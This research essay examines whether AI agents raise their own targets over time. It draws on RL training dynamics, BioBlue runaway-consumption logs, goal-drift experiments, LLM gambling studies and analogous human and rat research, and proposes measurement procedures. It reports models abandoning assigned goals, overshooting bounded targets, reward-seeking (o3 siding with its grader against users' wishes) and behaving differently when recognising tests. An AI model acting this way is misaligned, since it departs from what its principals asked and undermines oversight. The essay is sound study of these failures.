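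Each stage moves the model by at most 0.12 in KL divergence, but after five stages its divergence from the original is 1.96. In general, $n$ stages with penalty $\beta$ produce the same model as one stage with penalty $\beta/n$. With enough replacements of the reference model, the model ends up the same as if it had been trained with no penalty.

Liu and colleagues decided when to replace the reference by watching the training, but a program can also make that decision. In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the current model becomes the reference whenever its distance from the old reference passes a threshold. This works like the warehouse rule, with distance in place of stock. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a more gradual method, which periodically moves the reference part of the way towards the current model. This rule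 has no margin of its own, but training keeps changing the model to raise its score, so the reference keeps following.

A developer can instead return to the original model before each round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compared ways of starting successive rounds of training on human preferences and found that this one was the most robust, although it left the model less room to improve.

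### Would training produce a rising target?

An agent might learn to aim slightly above its last result and keep doing so after training ends. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether training favours this habit, but recent work on how training selects behaviours suggests when it might.

The standard an answer has to beat already rises during some kinds of training. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Liu and colleagues adapted, the model answers the same question several times. Each answer's advantage is the number of standard deviations its score lies above or below the group's average.

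Suppose a model is trained on a task that pays one point per unit. It aims for 100 units in 95 percent of attempts and 105 in the other 5 percent, and every attempt succeeds. The higher attempts have an advantage of about 4.4, so training makes them more common. Once 95 percent of attempts aim for 105, an attempt at 110 gets the same advantage. The model's results would keep rising, but it could learn each new target separately without ever learning to raise a target by itself. In that case, its target would stay where it was if training stopped.

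For training to strengthen a rule such as "aim above the last result", the model must already follow it sometimes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates that a behaviour's log-weight, which determines how likely it is, grows in each batch by

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

where $\pi$ is now the share of attempts that show the behaviour, $\bar{A}$ is their average advantage and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant. With equal advantages, a behaviour in 20 percent of attempts therefore gains ten times as much as one in 2 percent. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows in a toy model that a trait can spread without being rewarded if it tends to accompany actions that are. A trait that no attempt displays can't spread at all. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) adds that training can make a rare behaviour rarer. In its puzzles, small models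 that had seen few examples of switching to another option switched even less after reinforcement learning. Human writing is full of people trying to beat their last result, so a language model probably starts with some tendency to do the same.

A rising target must also produce more reward than the alternatives, so training should favour it mainly under three conditions. First, reward grows with the amount achieved, which gives the agent a reason to go beyond a fixed target of 100. Second, attempting too much reduces reward, for example because an agent that attempts more than it can manage gets nothing. Otherwise, aiming for as much as possible would do at least as well. Third, the most the agent can manage varies or grows as it works. If it were constant, a fixed target at that amount would do at least as well. A pass-or-fail test gives no reason to aim beyond the pass mark, and a reward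 that penalizes overshooting discourages raising the target.

Varied training might help a rising target spread, because a target of 100 suits one task while "more than last time" applies to many. Researchers have made a similar argument about reward-seeking, in which a model pursues whatever earns a high score instead of the task itself. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which reward-seeking can prevail even if it starts out very rare, as long as the training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more common, which could help test such arguments. But "as much as possible" also applies to many tasks, so the argument supports open-ended aims in general rather than rising targets in particular.

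The evidence on reward-seeking in real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its training, after teaching each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect, so the result may not hold for other models. Even a reward-seeker need not have a rising target, since it could want full marks on every task and nothing more.

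Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several motives that training would favour equally. The same problem applies to rising targets. One agent might want slightly more than last time, while another wants as much as possible but has learned not to overreach. The two could behave identically throughout training, but they would act differently if offered a large surplus at no risk, like the supplier's 3,000 half-price units.

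## Do language models abandon bounded targets over long tasks?

Training could make a language model prone to raising its targets, but those targets can also change after training. Suppose a language model takes over the warehouse with an instruction to keep 100 units in stock. That target could change in the model's weights, its context or its stored notes.

The weights are the numbers that determine how the model responds to any text. Further training changes them and may shift the model's targets, especially if the developer keeps replacing the reference model that anchors the training. The context is all the text the model can read during a task, including the instruction, the model's past orders and their results. If the model writes "100 went well, so aim for 103", that sentence becomes part of the context and can shape the next order. If the model also saves the sentence in a file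 of notes, it will read a target of 103 when it starts its next task.

A deployed model with fixed weights can drift only in its context or its notes. Drift in the context ends with the task, but notes can carry drift from one task to the next and let it build up for months. The model's target can still ratchet upward while the weights are fixed, because training may already have made the model likely to write sentences that raise it. Experiments so far mostly follow a model through a single task, so they test for drift in the context and reveal little about drift in the notes.

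### Two levels to hold for 100 steps

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models respect bounded goals over many steps. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple text tasks of 100 steps each, with ten runs per model:

- **Sustainability:** harvest potatoes that grow back more slowly when fewer remain.
- **One target:** keep a single internal level close to a target.
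- **Two targets:** do the same for two independent levels at once.
- **Balancing:** divide up to ten units a step between two goals, each of which yields less reward the more the model has already collected for it.

In the tasks with targets, the model decides how much to consume at each step. A level then changes by

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + c_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $x_t$ is the level, $c_t$ is the amount consumed and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random change. In the task with two targets, each target is 100. The model loses reward when a level is too far above or below its target, with a small tolerance range, and earns a separate reward for consuming. The instructions tell it to optimise for the best rewards.

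The random change averages −1, so the model needs to consume one unit per step on average, or about 100 units over the whole task. It can't consume a negative amount, so if a level is too high, the model has to consume nothing until the level falls. An excess of 50 units takes about 50 steps to disappear.

With one target, both models mostly succeeded, and their rare failures did not keep escalating. With two, both models pushed one level far beyond its target, often after dozens of competent steps, and sometimes neglected the other. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that some runs succeeded to the end, but that once the models switch to this behaviour, "they usually do not recover".

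The other two tasks are less relevant to bounded targets. In the potato task, GPT-4o mini harvested less than it could have. At the end of one run, it was still repeating harvests of two, three and four potatoes, although the stock was back at 20 after every harvest. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much for the best long-term yield, but never wiped out the crop. In the balancing task, both models often gave everything to one goal. Neither goal had an upper limit, however, and the model could collect only ten units a step in total, so the models were neglecting one goal rather than abandoning a limit.

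### How the runaway runs unfold

Three of the published logs show GPT-4o mini overshooting the second of its two targets:

| Start of the lasting overconsumption | Consumption after that | Final excess over the target |
|---|---|---|
| Step 42 | About 5 units a step on average | 227 |
| Step 67 | 5 units a step | 131 |
| Step 31 | 15 units, then usually 5 more each time | 10,978 |

In the run with the largest excess, consumption reached 325 units at step 99, and the model consumed about 11,000 units in total to meet a need of about 100. This is plainly wrong, but rising consumption doesn't by itself show that the model's target was rising.

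The same log contains evidence against a rising target. While the second level kept climbing, the model held the first within about ten units of its target, so it had not lost track of the task altogether. At step 45 it consumed 80 units for the second level. At step 46, with the first level two units short, it consumed five units for that level and none for the second. At step 47 it consumed 85 for the second level, the next number in the series. Food was unlimited, and the model could have supplied both levels at step 46. If it had been trying to reach a new, higher target for the second level, it would have had no reason to skip a step, so it looks more as if it was continuing a list of numbers.

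A run of the balancing task shows the same kind of sequence. GPT-4o mini divided its ten units 5–5, then 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10, and ended with 125 units for one goal and 1,105 for the other, even though the instructions explicitly recommended balance. The sequence stopped at 0–10 because the model could not allocate fewer than zero units, whereas the task with two targets had no limit that stopped consumption from rising by five each time.

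The run that began to overconsume at step 67 is different again. By step 62 the second level was already 48 units too high. The model then consumed almost nothing for it for a few steps, which brought the excess down to 31. After that, it consumed a constant five units a step, and the level rose because this was more than one unit a step.

In the run that ended 227 units too high, the model was still consuming three to five units a step at the end. The excess stayed between 227 and 232 over the last five steps only because the random changes were unusually negative. With average random changes, it would have kept rising, so the steady level doesn't show that the target rose and then settled.

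### Other explanations

One possible explanation is that a model pursues the reward for consumption without changing its target. Suppose each unit consumed earns one point, and each unit of excess subtracts one point per step. When the level is hundreds of units too high, another unit consumed at step 50 earns one point and loses about 50 by the end of the task. A model that planned ahead would stop, but one that attended only to the immediate reward might not. The reward can't be the whole explanation, though, because the task with one target also rewarded the action, and both models usually handled that task well.

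The models' success with one target also counts against a simple ratchet, in which meeting a target leads a model to raise it. A model that held a single level for 100 steps should have raised that level too. To fit these results, the ratchet would have to operate only when there is a second target, and it isn't obvious why it would.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations for the failures. The models may copy the pattern of their recent actions instead of following the original instructions. They may default to maximizing when uncertain. Training may have taught them to add goals together in a way that makes neglecting one of them acceptable. Long repetition may also shift their internal state. *BioBlue*, in what appears to be a later abstract, favours the copying explanation and calls it an open question why the failures occur only with more than one objective.

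Copying fits the logs best, although the logs are a selected sample. Pihlakas and colleagues read individual runs because failures begin at different steps and affect different targets, so averages would hide them. That is a good reason, but it is easier to find a striking pattern in a log than to decide beforehand what would count as one. The study shows that the two models tested, both from 2024, could fail at a very easy regulation task. However, the paper gives no overall failure rates, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer models.

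### Copying the record

Research on goal drift, an agent's departure over time from its assigned goal, provides better evidence about copying. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a simulated investment fund. A model might have the goal of minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, while client emails and news articles pressed it to pursue profit. The main drift score is the share of the budget invested in stocks that suited the goal in an undisturbed run, minus the share under pressure. A model that invested 80 percent correctly when undisturbed and 60 percent under pressure would score 0.2.

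After 30 steps, drift scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 for models given a plain instruction to maximize profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 for those given a plain instruction to minimize emissions. A more forceful instruction to ignore everything except the goal greatly reduced the drift.

In a harder version, the model first had to pursue profit as a temporary means and then return to cutting emissions. Longer profit phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64. The models were more likely to keep old stocks they should have sold than to buy new ones that didn't suit the goal.

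Arike and colleagues then tested two explanations. To see whether the instruction had become too distant, they replaced the temporary phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single word fragment, and most of the drift disappeared. To test the copying explanation, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with a meaningless sentence. The models drifted more when the context contained more of these replies, and the models that drifted most in the original test tended to be the most affected. Arike and colleagues consider this only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

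Newer models withstand the pressure much better, but some still copy another model's drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted in 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

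In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the model's instructions from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting usually switched. The effect also depends on the task. When the models took over a hospital queue where they had to put insured patients first, most recovered from GPT-4o mini's mistakes.

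These experiments support copying as an explanation for BioBlue, but they don't show a reference level moving. Neither "maximize profit" nor "minimize emissions" sets a level that counts as enough, so a model that switches from one to the other has exchanged one open-ended goal for another. A comparable test of a bounded goal would be to ask the model for a 5 percent return and see whether it began to pursue 6 percent after achieving that.

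Unlike BioBlue, goal-drift studies check what goal a model says it is pursuing. Arike and colleagues asked each model this at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a goal that conflicted with its instructions, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs of the hardest version. In tests by Menon and colleagues, some models identified the correct goal and invested new money correctly, but didn't sell the old stocks. A model's behaviour can therefore depart from a target that it still states correctly, which is a reason to measure behaviour and stated goals separately.

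### Outcomes judged by comparison

A reference level can also affect how a model values what it gets. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) adapts an experiment that Hayes and Wedell ran on people. A model learns about eight options in four fixed pairs. Each time it chooses, it sees what both options in the pair would have paid. It then chooses between options from different pairs, without seeing the results.

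Suppose one pair of options yields 20 and 25 points on average, and another yields 30 and 35. Choosing between the 25 and the 30, a reward maximizer takes the 30, but a learner that remembers only how each option compared with its partner prefers the 25. Its reference level is the average of each pair, so it has stored the 25 as 2.5 points above that level and the 30 as 2.5 points below.

Each pair of options has its own reference level, so judging options against that level can change how they rank. Hayes and Wedell found that people frequently make this mistake. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) reports similar biases in language models and extends the comparison to a wider set of choice tasks.

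This bias is more directly relevant to reference levels than goal drift is, because the standard comes from the model's recent experience. But the standard is used to compare options, and it differs between pairs of options without necessarily rising over time. A model with this bias might undervalue 30 because it was just shown 35, yet have no amount that it would treat as enough.

### Targets that models set for themselves

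The closest evidence of a rising reference level comes from a gambling experiment. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six small or older models 100 dollars and let them choose each round between leaving and taking one of three gambles. The riskiest gamble had a 10 percent chance of paying nine times the stake, and the safest had a 50 percent chance of paying 1.8 times the stake. Every gamble lost 10 percent of the stake on average, so a model that wanted the highest expected balance should have left at once.

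In half of the games, the instructions asked the model to set its own target. The program showed it that target again in the next round, much as a stored note would. Here is what happened under the four kinds of instruction, with 2,400 games for each:

| Instructions | Games that ended in bankruptcy | Games in which the model raised its target |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition, or "maximize reward" only | About 19% | 11–17% |
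| Set a target, with or without "maximize reward" | About 36% | 48–50% |

In one game, GPT-4o mini had doubled its money to 200 dollars by the seventh round. It then named a target of at least 500 dollars, to provide a "substantial buffer for future rounds".

Asking the models to choose a target made them go bankrupt more often in this game, but telling them to maximize their reward did not. Although a target is supposed to mark a stopping point, the models often treated it as a reason to continue. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, down to 66 dollars, kept playing to try to reach at least 100.

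The difference in how often models raised their targets depends on what counts as a target. The broad count includes phrases such as "reach $150", even when nobody has asked the model for a goal. Counting only explicit goals, Lee and colleagues found that the rate of raised targets was about zero when the model wasn't asked for a goal and 25 to 37 percent when it was. A model that never states a target can't raise one, so this comparison is less informative than it looks, but 25 to 37 percent is still substantial.

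To show a ratchet, the increases would have to follow success and outweigh the reductions. Lee and colleagues partly tested this by counting an increase only if the balance had already reached the old target. For the four models they tested through the developers' online services, such increases were still more common when the instructions asked for a target. They don't report how much more common, and they don't compare increases with reductions, so a model that moved its target up and down equally often could have the same score as one that only moved it up.

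Copying seems to matter less in gambling than in the investment fund. In a related slot-machine game, Lee and colleagues added an example of either a cautious player or one who kept raising the stakes. The choice of example made a clear difference in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when free to choose its stakes, went bankrupt in 21 percent of games after the cautious example and 52 percent after the example with rising stakes. An arithmetic error in the examples made raising the stakes look somewhat more profitable, which may explain part of that gap. A single example also influences a model less than dozens of its own past actions.

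Raised targets coincided with riskier behaviour in some models but not in others. When the prompt asked for a target, the share of games in which Gemma-2-9B raised its target went from zero to 35 percent, but its bankruptcy rate rose only from 10.6 to 10.9 percent. For GPT-4.1 mini, the share of games with a raised target rose from 2 to 52 percent, and the bankruptcy rate rose from 6 to 33 percent.

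Stakes can also rise while the target stays the same. In the slot-machine game, a win paid three times the stake, a net gain of twice the stake. Suppose a model wants only to get back to its starting 100 dollars and always bets enough to do so with one win. At 90 dollars it bets 5. If it loses, it has 85 and must bet 7.50, and after another loss it must bet 11.25. Each loss raises the next stake by half. Lee and colleagues found language about recovering losses throughout the riskier games, and when models could choose their stakes, the share of the balance they bet rose by an average of 58 percent after a loss. Some of this escalation probably came from models trying to get back to their starting balance.

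## How could a drifting reference level be measured from behaviour?

A gambling model that raises its stakes after every loss may only be trying to get back to 100 dollars. To find out whether its target has moved, an experimenter has to measure the target separately from the effort the model puts into reaching it, and repeat the measurement as the model's history changes. No published experiment seems to have done all of this with an artificial agent, but economists and animal psychologists have tried most of the steps.

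### Finding the level

The simplest way to find a reference level is to see where the agent stops. Suppose the warehouse program can order any number of units for a small fee per unit. If it has a reference level of 100, it stops at 100 whether the fee is 1 point or half a point. An agent that always prefers more may also stop, because each extra unit is worth less to it than the last. If the 100th unit is worth 1 point and the 200th is worth half a point, this agent stops at 100 when the fee is 1 point and at 200 when the fee is half a point. The experimenter should vary the fee, since a stopping point that moves a lot with the fee isn't a reference level.

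*Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (Thakral and Tô, 2021) used records of more than 170 million New York taxi trips to estimate a moving reference level from the times when drivers stopped work. After 8.5 hours, a driver whose earnings for the day were 10 percent higher was 3 percent more likely to stop. If the extra money came in the last hour, he was 10 percent more likely to stop, but extra money from the first four hours made little or no difference. A good hour tends to be followed by another, so a driver who simply wanted more money would have had a reason to continue. Thakral and Tô explain the pattern with a reference level that adjusts when earnings differ from what the driver expected, closing about 40 percent of the gap within one hour and 90 percent within four.

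An earlier study of New York drivers, *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, found that a driver's estimated level varied widely from day to day and that most shifts ended before he reached it. It concluded that reference levels were not important to drivers' decisions. But it assumed a single level for each day, so a level that moved during the day could have looked like noise.

Another method is to ask people which outcomes they would find equally good. In *Reference Point Adaptation* (2006), Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues asked students to imagine that a share they had bought for 30 dollars had risen to 36, and to name the price that would make them just as happy a month later. The average answer was 40.24 dollars, which implies that their reference level had risen by 4.24. Students who imagined a fall to 24 dollars said that a further fall to 21.49 would make them equally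 sad, which implies that their level had dropped by only 2.51. Arkes and colleagues found the same asymmetry when real money was at stake, and *A Cross-Cultural Study of Reference Point Adaptation* (2007) found it in China, Korea and the United States.

This asymmetry is a ratchet, but it doesn't make the goal open-ended. The level moved only part of the way towards each new price, and wanting a higher price doesn't make a share rise. Also, the question about happiness measures a feeling, so a student could be harder to please at 36 dollars without needing more money.

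### A procedure

An artificial agent has one great advantage as an experimental subject, which is that a laboratory can copy it. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Put identical copies of the agent in the same situation and offer each one extra units for a small fee, starting from different amounts of stock. The estimated level is the stock at which a copy accepts half of the offers.
2. Assign the copies at random to three histories. "Successful" copies usually reach their level, "unsuccessful" copies usually fall short, and "supplied" copies receive the same amounts as the successful ones whatever they do.
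3. Return every copy to the original situation, with the same stock, storage space and prices, and estimate its level again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for at least 20 rounds.
5. End the successes and keep estimating until the level stops changing.
6. Bring the successes back and see whether the level rises faster than it did originally.

In the cocaine experiments, a rat could reach its target only by taking the drug, so the effect of reaching the target was mixed with the effect of exposure. Comparing the successful copies with the supplied copies helps separate the two. If both drift equally, exposure to large amounts is enough to move the level. If only the successful copies drift, the change depends on achieving the target.

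The offers themselves could affect the agent, for example by suggesting that more is available. To avoid this with language models, *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, 2025) proposes copying the conversation so far, putting the test questions to the copy and then discarding it. The original run continues unaffected by the questions. The laboratory must also decide what to pass to the model from one round to the next. If it passes on only the model's notes and the level still drifts, the notes are enough to transmit the drift.

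A measure of drift must be able to go down as well as up. Menon and colleagues score a model's drift by what it holds at each step instead of by a running total, so a model that returns to its goal can return to a score of zero. With a running total, a level that had fallen back would still look high.

### What different agents would do

Suppose the agent's first estimated level is 100 units and it has room for 200. The table shows what four kinds of agent should do when extra units cost almost nothing:

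| Test | Fixed level | Level that shifts and settles | Ratchet | Plain maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many successes | Stops at 100 every time | Stopping point rises by smaller and smaller steps, then levels off | Stopping point keeps rising until the agent runs out of room | Takes all 200 from the start |
| Successes end | No change | Level falls back towards its starting point | Level stays high or falls more slowly than it rose | Still takes all it can |
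| Windfall of stock | Orders nothing until stock falls below 100 | Orders nothing at first; level rises part of the way, then returns | Orders nothing at first, then aims above the new amount | Keeps ordering while it has room |
| Loss of stock | Rebuilds to 100 | Rebuilds to a slightly lower level than before | Rebuilds to its old level or close to it | Rebuilds to 200 |
| Room raised to 400 | No change | No lasting change | Starts rising again if it had stalled at 200 | Takes 400 at once |

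The windfall and the loss push the agent away from its reference level and show what it does to get back. The same logic distinguishes a fever from overheating. The prediction for the ratchet assumes that a windfall counts as a success, and the supplied copies would test that assumption.

If a taxi driver received an unexpected 100 dollars in the morning, his reference level would rise by about 90 dollars within four hours, and by evening he would work as if he had never received the money. Thakral and Tô make this point about a field experiment that gave people surprise cash in the morning. Finding no effect on the day's work wouldn't rule out a reference level that had moved in the meantime, so a laboratory experiment should measure behaviour immediately after the windfall and again several rounds later.

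When a reference level stops rising, the best way to find out why is to raise the agent's capacity. An anchor may be holding the level in place, or the agent may have reached the limit of its capacity. The level should start rising again only if capacity was the limit.

### Rats that were used to more

Psychologists have compared how animals with different histories behave in the same situation since at least 1942, when Leo Crespi trained rats to run down an alley for food. Some got as many as 256 pellets a run and others as few as one. When he gave them all 16, rats used to larger rewards ran more slowly than rats that had always had 16. This effect is called successive negative contrast, and Charles Flaherty and others later studied it with sugar water.

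In *Hypoalgesia Induced by Reward Devaluation in Rats*, one group of rats drank a 32 percent sugar solution for 16 sessions while another drank a 4 percent solution. Both groups then got the 4 percent solution. The rats that had been switched from 32 percent drank significantly less than the others in the first session after the change, but not in the following two.

Both sets of rats were offered the same drink, so their histories must have caused the difference. Contrast is therefore good evidence that animals judge a reward against what they have had before, but we can learn little from it about how much they would count as enough. A rat trying to get its former amount of sugar would have to drink eight times as much of the weaker solution, yet these rats drank less. They may have been disappointed, or looking for the better drink elsewhere. Their quick recovery is also evidence against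 a ratchet, which should keep the level high for longer.

An animal can like a drink less and still drink the same amount. *Contexts Control Negative Contrast and Restrict the Expression of Flavor Preference Conditioning* reports an experiment in which rats drank the 4 percent solution in two places, one where they had previously drunk the 32 percent solution and one where they had not. In the place they associated with the stronger solution, they licked in shorter bursts for the first two minutes, a sign that they liked the drink less. They drank about the same amount in both places, though the test had a statistical power of only 10 percent and could easily have missed a difference. The shorter bursts also suggest that a reference level can be tied to a place. A laboratory that tested its copies only in a new situation might therefore miss drift that they would show in the original one.

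The sixth step of the procedure comes from experiments on running speed. When rats are switched from a large reward to a small one, they soon run at the same speed as rats that have only ever had the small one. But *Reward magnitude shifts* found that rats adjusted faster to the large reward if they had received it before. An agent whose level seems to have returned to normal may likewise still be affected by its earlier successes.

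### How many rounds are enough?

Suppose each estimate of the level has a standard deviation of 5 units, and the true level rises by 0.5 units a round. The experimenter fits a straight line to the estimates from $n$ rounds. The standard error of its slope, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n(n^2-1)/12}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one estimate. This gives about 0.55 after 10 rounds and 0.19 after 20. A slope usually has to be about two standard errors from zero to count as statistically significant, so the shorter test would detect this drift only about 15 percent of the time, compared with about 73 percent for the longer one. Ten rounds would probably miss a drift that adds 50 units in a hundred rounds.

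Running the experiment for longer improves precision more than adding copies does. One copy followed for 20 rounds gives about as precise a slope as eight copies followed for 10 rounds.

It takes longer still to tell a ratchet from a level that will settle. Suppose both start at 100 and gain a margin of 1 each round, but an anchor pulls the second back by 5% of its distance from 100. After ten rounds the ratchet is at 110 and the anchored level is at 108. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 5, a single pair of estimates can't separate them. After 50 rounds the difference is obvious, with the ratchet at 150 and the anchored level at 118.5.

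The scoring must also count changes in both directions. Arike and colleagues set the drift score to zero whenever a model did better under pressure than in the matching undisturbed run, then averaged the scores over 20 random seeds (numbers that fix the chance events in a run). This makes little difference to scores as large as theirs, but it could show a small drift where there is none. For example, if the differences between paired runs varied around zero with a standard deviation of 5, the average score would be about 2.

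### Random movement that looks like a trend

These calculations assume that errors in different rounds are unrelated. Suppose instead that the level moves up or down at random each round, with a standard deviation of 2 units. It has no tendency to rise, but each movement carries over into every later estimate. A few early increases can therefore keep the level high for the rest of the experiment and make a line fitted to the estimates slope upwards.

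If the experimenter still assumes a standard error of 0.19, about 47 percent of such runs will show a significant trend over 20 rounds, and half of those trends will be upward. This mistake is more common in longer runs, and would happen about 85 percent of the time with 80 rounds and the matching formula.

Extra copies are essential here. If 20 copies wander independently, some go up and others go down. The experimenter can use the spread in their slopes to calculate the standard error of the average slope. Over 20 rounds this is about 0.12, so a shared drift of 0.5 would stand out.

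### Inferring a reward that changes

Offers and stopping points can be used only when the experimenter can arrange them. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses ordinary behaviour to infer a reward function that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. A changing reward makes this worse, according to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), because the ambiguity can arise again at every time step.

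Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, reduce the ambiguity by assuming that the reward changes slowly and combines a few fixed patterns:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s), \qquad \alpha_{k,t} = \alpha_{k,t-1} + \varepsilon_{k,t}$$

Each pattern $u_k$ gives a reward for every state $s$. Its weight $\alpha_{k,t}$ changes by a small random amount $\varepsilon_{k,t}$ at each step. The method finds the patterns and weights that best explain the observed choices.

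For thirsty mice exploring a maze with 127 junctions and end points, the method found two reward patterns, one for reaching the water and one for going home. Water was more rewarding when a mouse entered the maze, and home was more rewarding after about six seconds. The model was much better at predicting trips that weren't used to fit it than methods that assume a fixed reward.

A laboratory could adapt the method by treating the agent's stock as the state. One pattern might reward stock up to 100 units and another up to 150, so a shift in weight from the first to the second would suggest a rising reference level. To separate a trend from random wandering, the experimenter could fit a second version that adds a constant drift to the weights at every step, then check which version better predicts the behaviour of copies left out of the fitting.

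The method can recover rewards only up to an added constant, so it can't detect a standard that an agent merely subtracts from all its rewards, as a centered learner does. It can detect a level beyond which extra stock stops being valuable, but only if the agent has chances to exceed it. It also needs more than a hundred runs, which are easier to get from copies of a program than from mice.

A model that assumes slow change is unsuitable if the target jumps. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) models an animal as switching between separate goals, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) models the reward and the switching as dependent on the animal's recent history. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small neural network to summarise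 the whole history. They tested it on a simulated agent with a hidden count of the barriers it had hit. Each barrier raised the chance that the agent would give up its goal by 15 percentage points, up to 90 percent. The network's estimate of the agent's current goal followed this count closely, although the network was not given the count.

A hidden count of successes could drive a ratchet in much the same way. But the experimenter has to choose the number of possible goals in advance. If the choices were levels of 100, 150 and 200, the method would assign 200 to an agent whose level rises endlessly, making the level look settled.

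### Other reasons for a rising estimate

Practice may make an agent better at getting units, so it gets more of them even if its goal hasn't changed. The test should therefore require no skill. A yes-or-no offer of ten more units is better than a task in which the agent has to find them.

The copies may also have learned different facts. Successful copies may have found that suppliers are reliable, while unsuccessful ones may have learned to keep a reserve. Before each test, the experimenter should give all the copies the same accurate information about supply and demand. Arkes and colleagues faced a similar problem, because students who saw a share rise might have expected it to keep rising. In one version of their experiment, a coin toss decided each price change, so earlier changes did not help predict the next.

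With language models, copying of earlier actions is a serious rival explanation for escalation, as the runs of Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest. Pihlakas proposes showing a model only the current state, so that it has no earlier actions to copy. That would also remove any reference level held in the context, so if the escalation stopped, we couldn't tell which of the two had caused it. A more informative control would give some instances of the model a summary of their successes without their past orders, and others a list of rising orders without any successes. Escalation should appear in the first group if the reference level rises with success, and in the second if the model is imitating earlier orders.

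Instructions need to be identical and explicit. When Menon and colleagues clearly told GPT-5 mini that its budget included the stocks it already held, it consistently followed the assigned goal, which it had struggled to do under a vaguer prompt. Reports of success should give only the result, because a message such as "Great work, keep going!" might act as an instruction and raise the model's target directly. In another test by Menon and colleagues, a user message contradicted the goal in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation. GPT-5.1 always kept to the system prompt, but Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user.

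Finally, a model that recognises the test might stop at 100 because it expects the experimenter to approve. For a similar reason, the Swedish lottery researchers left the lottery out of their invitation letter. A laboratory could hide some offers in routine supplier emails and label others openly as tests. If the model accepts more units in the emails, awareness of the test is probably affecting the estimate. If it accepts the same number in both, it may be unaffected, or it may have recognised both as tests. The network's internal activations might help to tell which.

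## Could the reference level be found inside a network?

Even if a model recognises a test, its network still has to work out how much to order. Its reference level may therefore show up in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. To show that it had found the level there, a laboratory would need an internal quantity that passes three tests:

1. It predicts where the agent stops.
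2. It changes with the agent's history of success.
3. The stopping point moves when the experimenter alters the quantity directly.

No published study appears to have found a drifting target inside a network. The closest studies have found either fixed goals or quantities that change with success but are probably not targets.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple formula that estimates something from a network's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

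$$\hat r = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

Here $h_1$ to $h_d$ are the activations and $\hat r$ is the estimated reference level. The researcher chooses $b$ and the weights to fit the stopping points in one set of runs, then checks the estimates on other runs.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a more complex probe predicted how settled a model was on its next action, with a correlation of 0.77. But when the researchers altered the same activations to change the action, they got the intended action in only 3.6 percent of cases, no more often than with random changes.

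Adding chosen numbers to the activations in this way is called steering. Researchers often find the numbers by subtracting the average activations in one condition from those in another. They can also copy activations from one run into another. Steering too strongly can break the model. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports that moderate steering made a model reason for longer or shorter, but strong steering made it repeat the same steps without progress. Someone who only counted steps could mistake this repetition for a higher target.

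### Target, forecast or average?

After twenty successes, a warehouse agent may have a higher target. It probably also expects higher scores, and its recent average stock is higher too. A probe trained to find the target could detect any of these, since they all rise together.

The experimenter can distinguish a reward forecast from a target by changing the forecast without changing what the agent should want. Suppose the agent learns that it will receive 20 extra points every evening, whatever it does. Its forecast of reward should rise, but it has no new reason to order stock. If the internal quantity rises and the agent still stops at 100 units, the quantity is probably a forecast. If the agent also orders more, its expectations may be helping to set its target.

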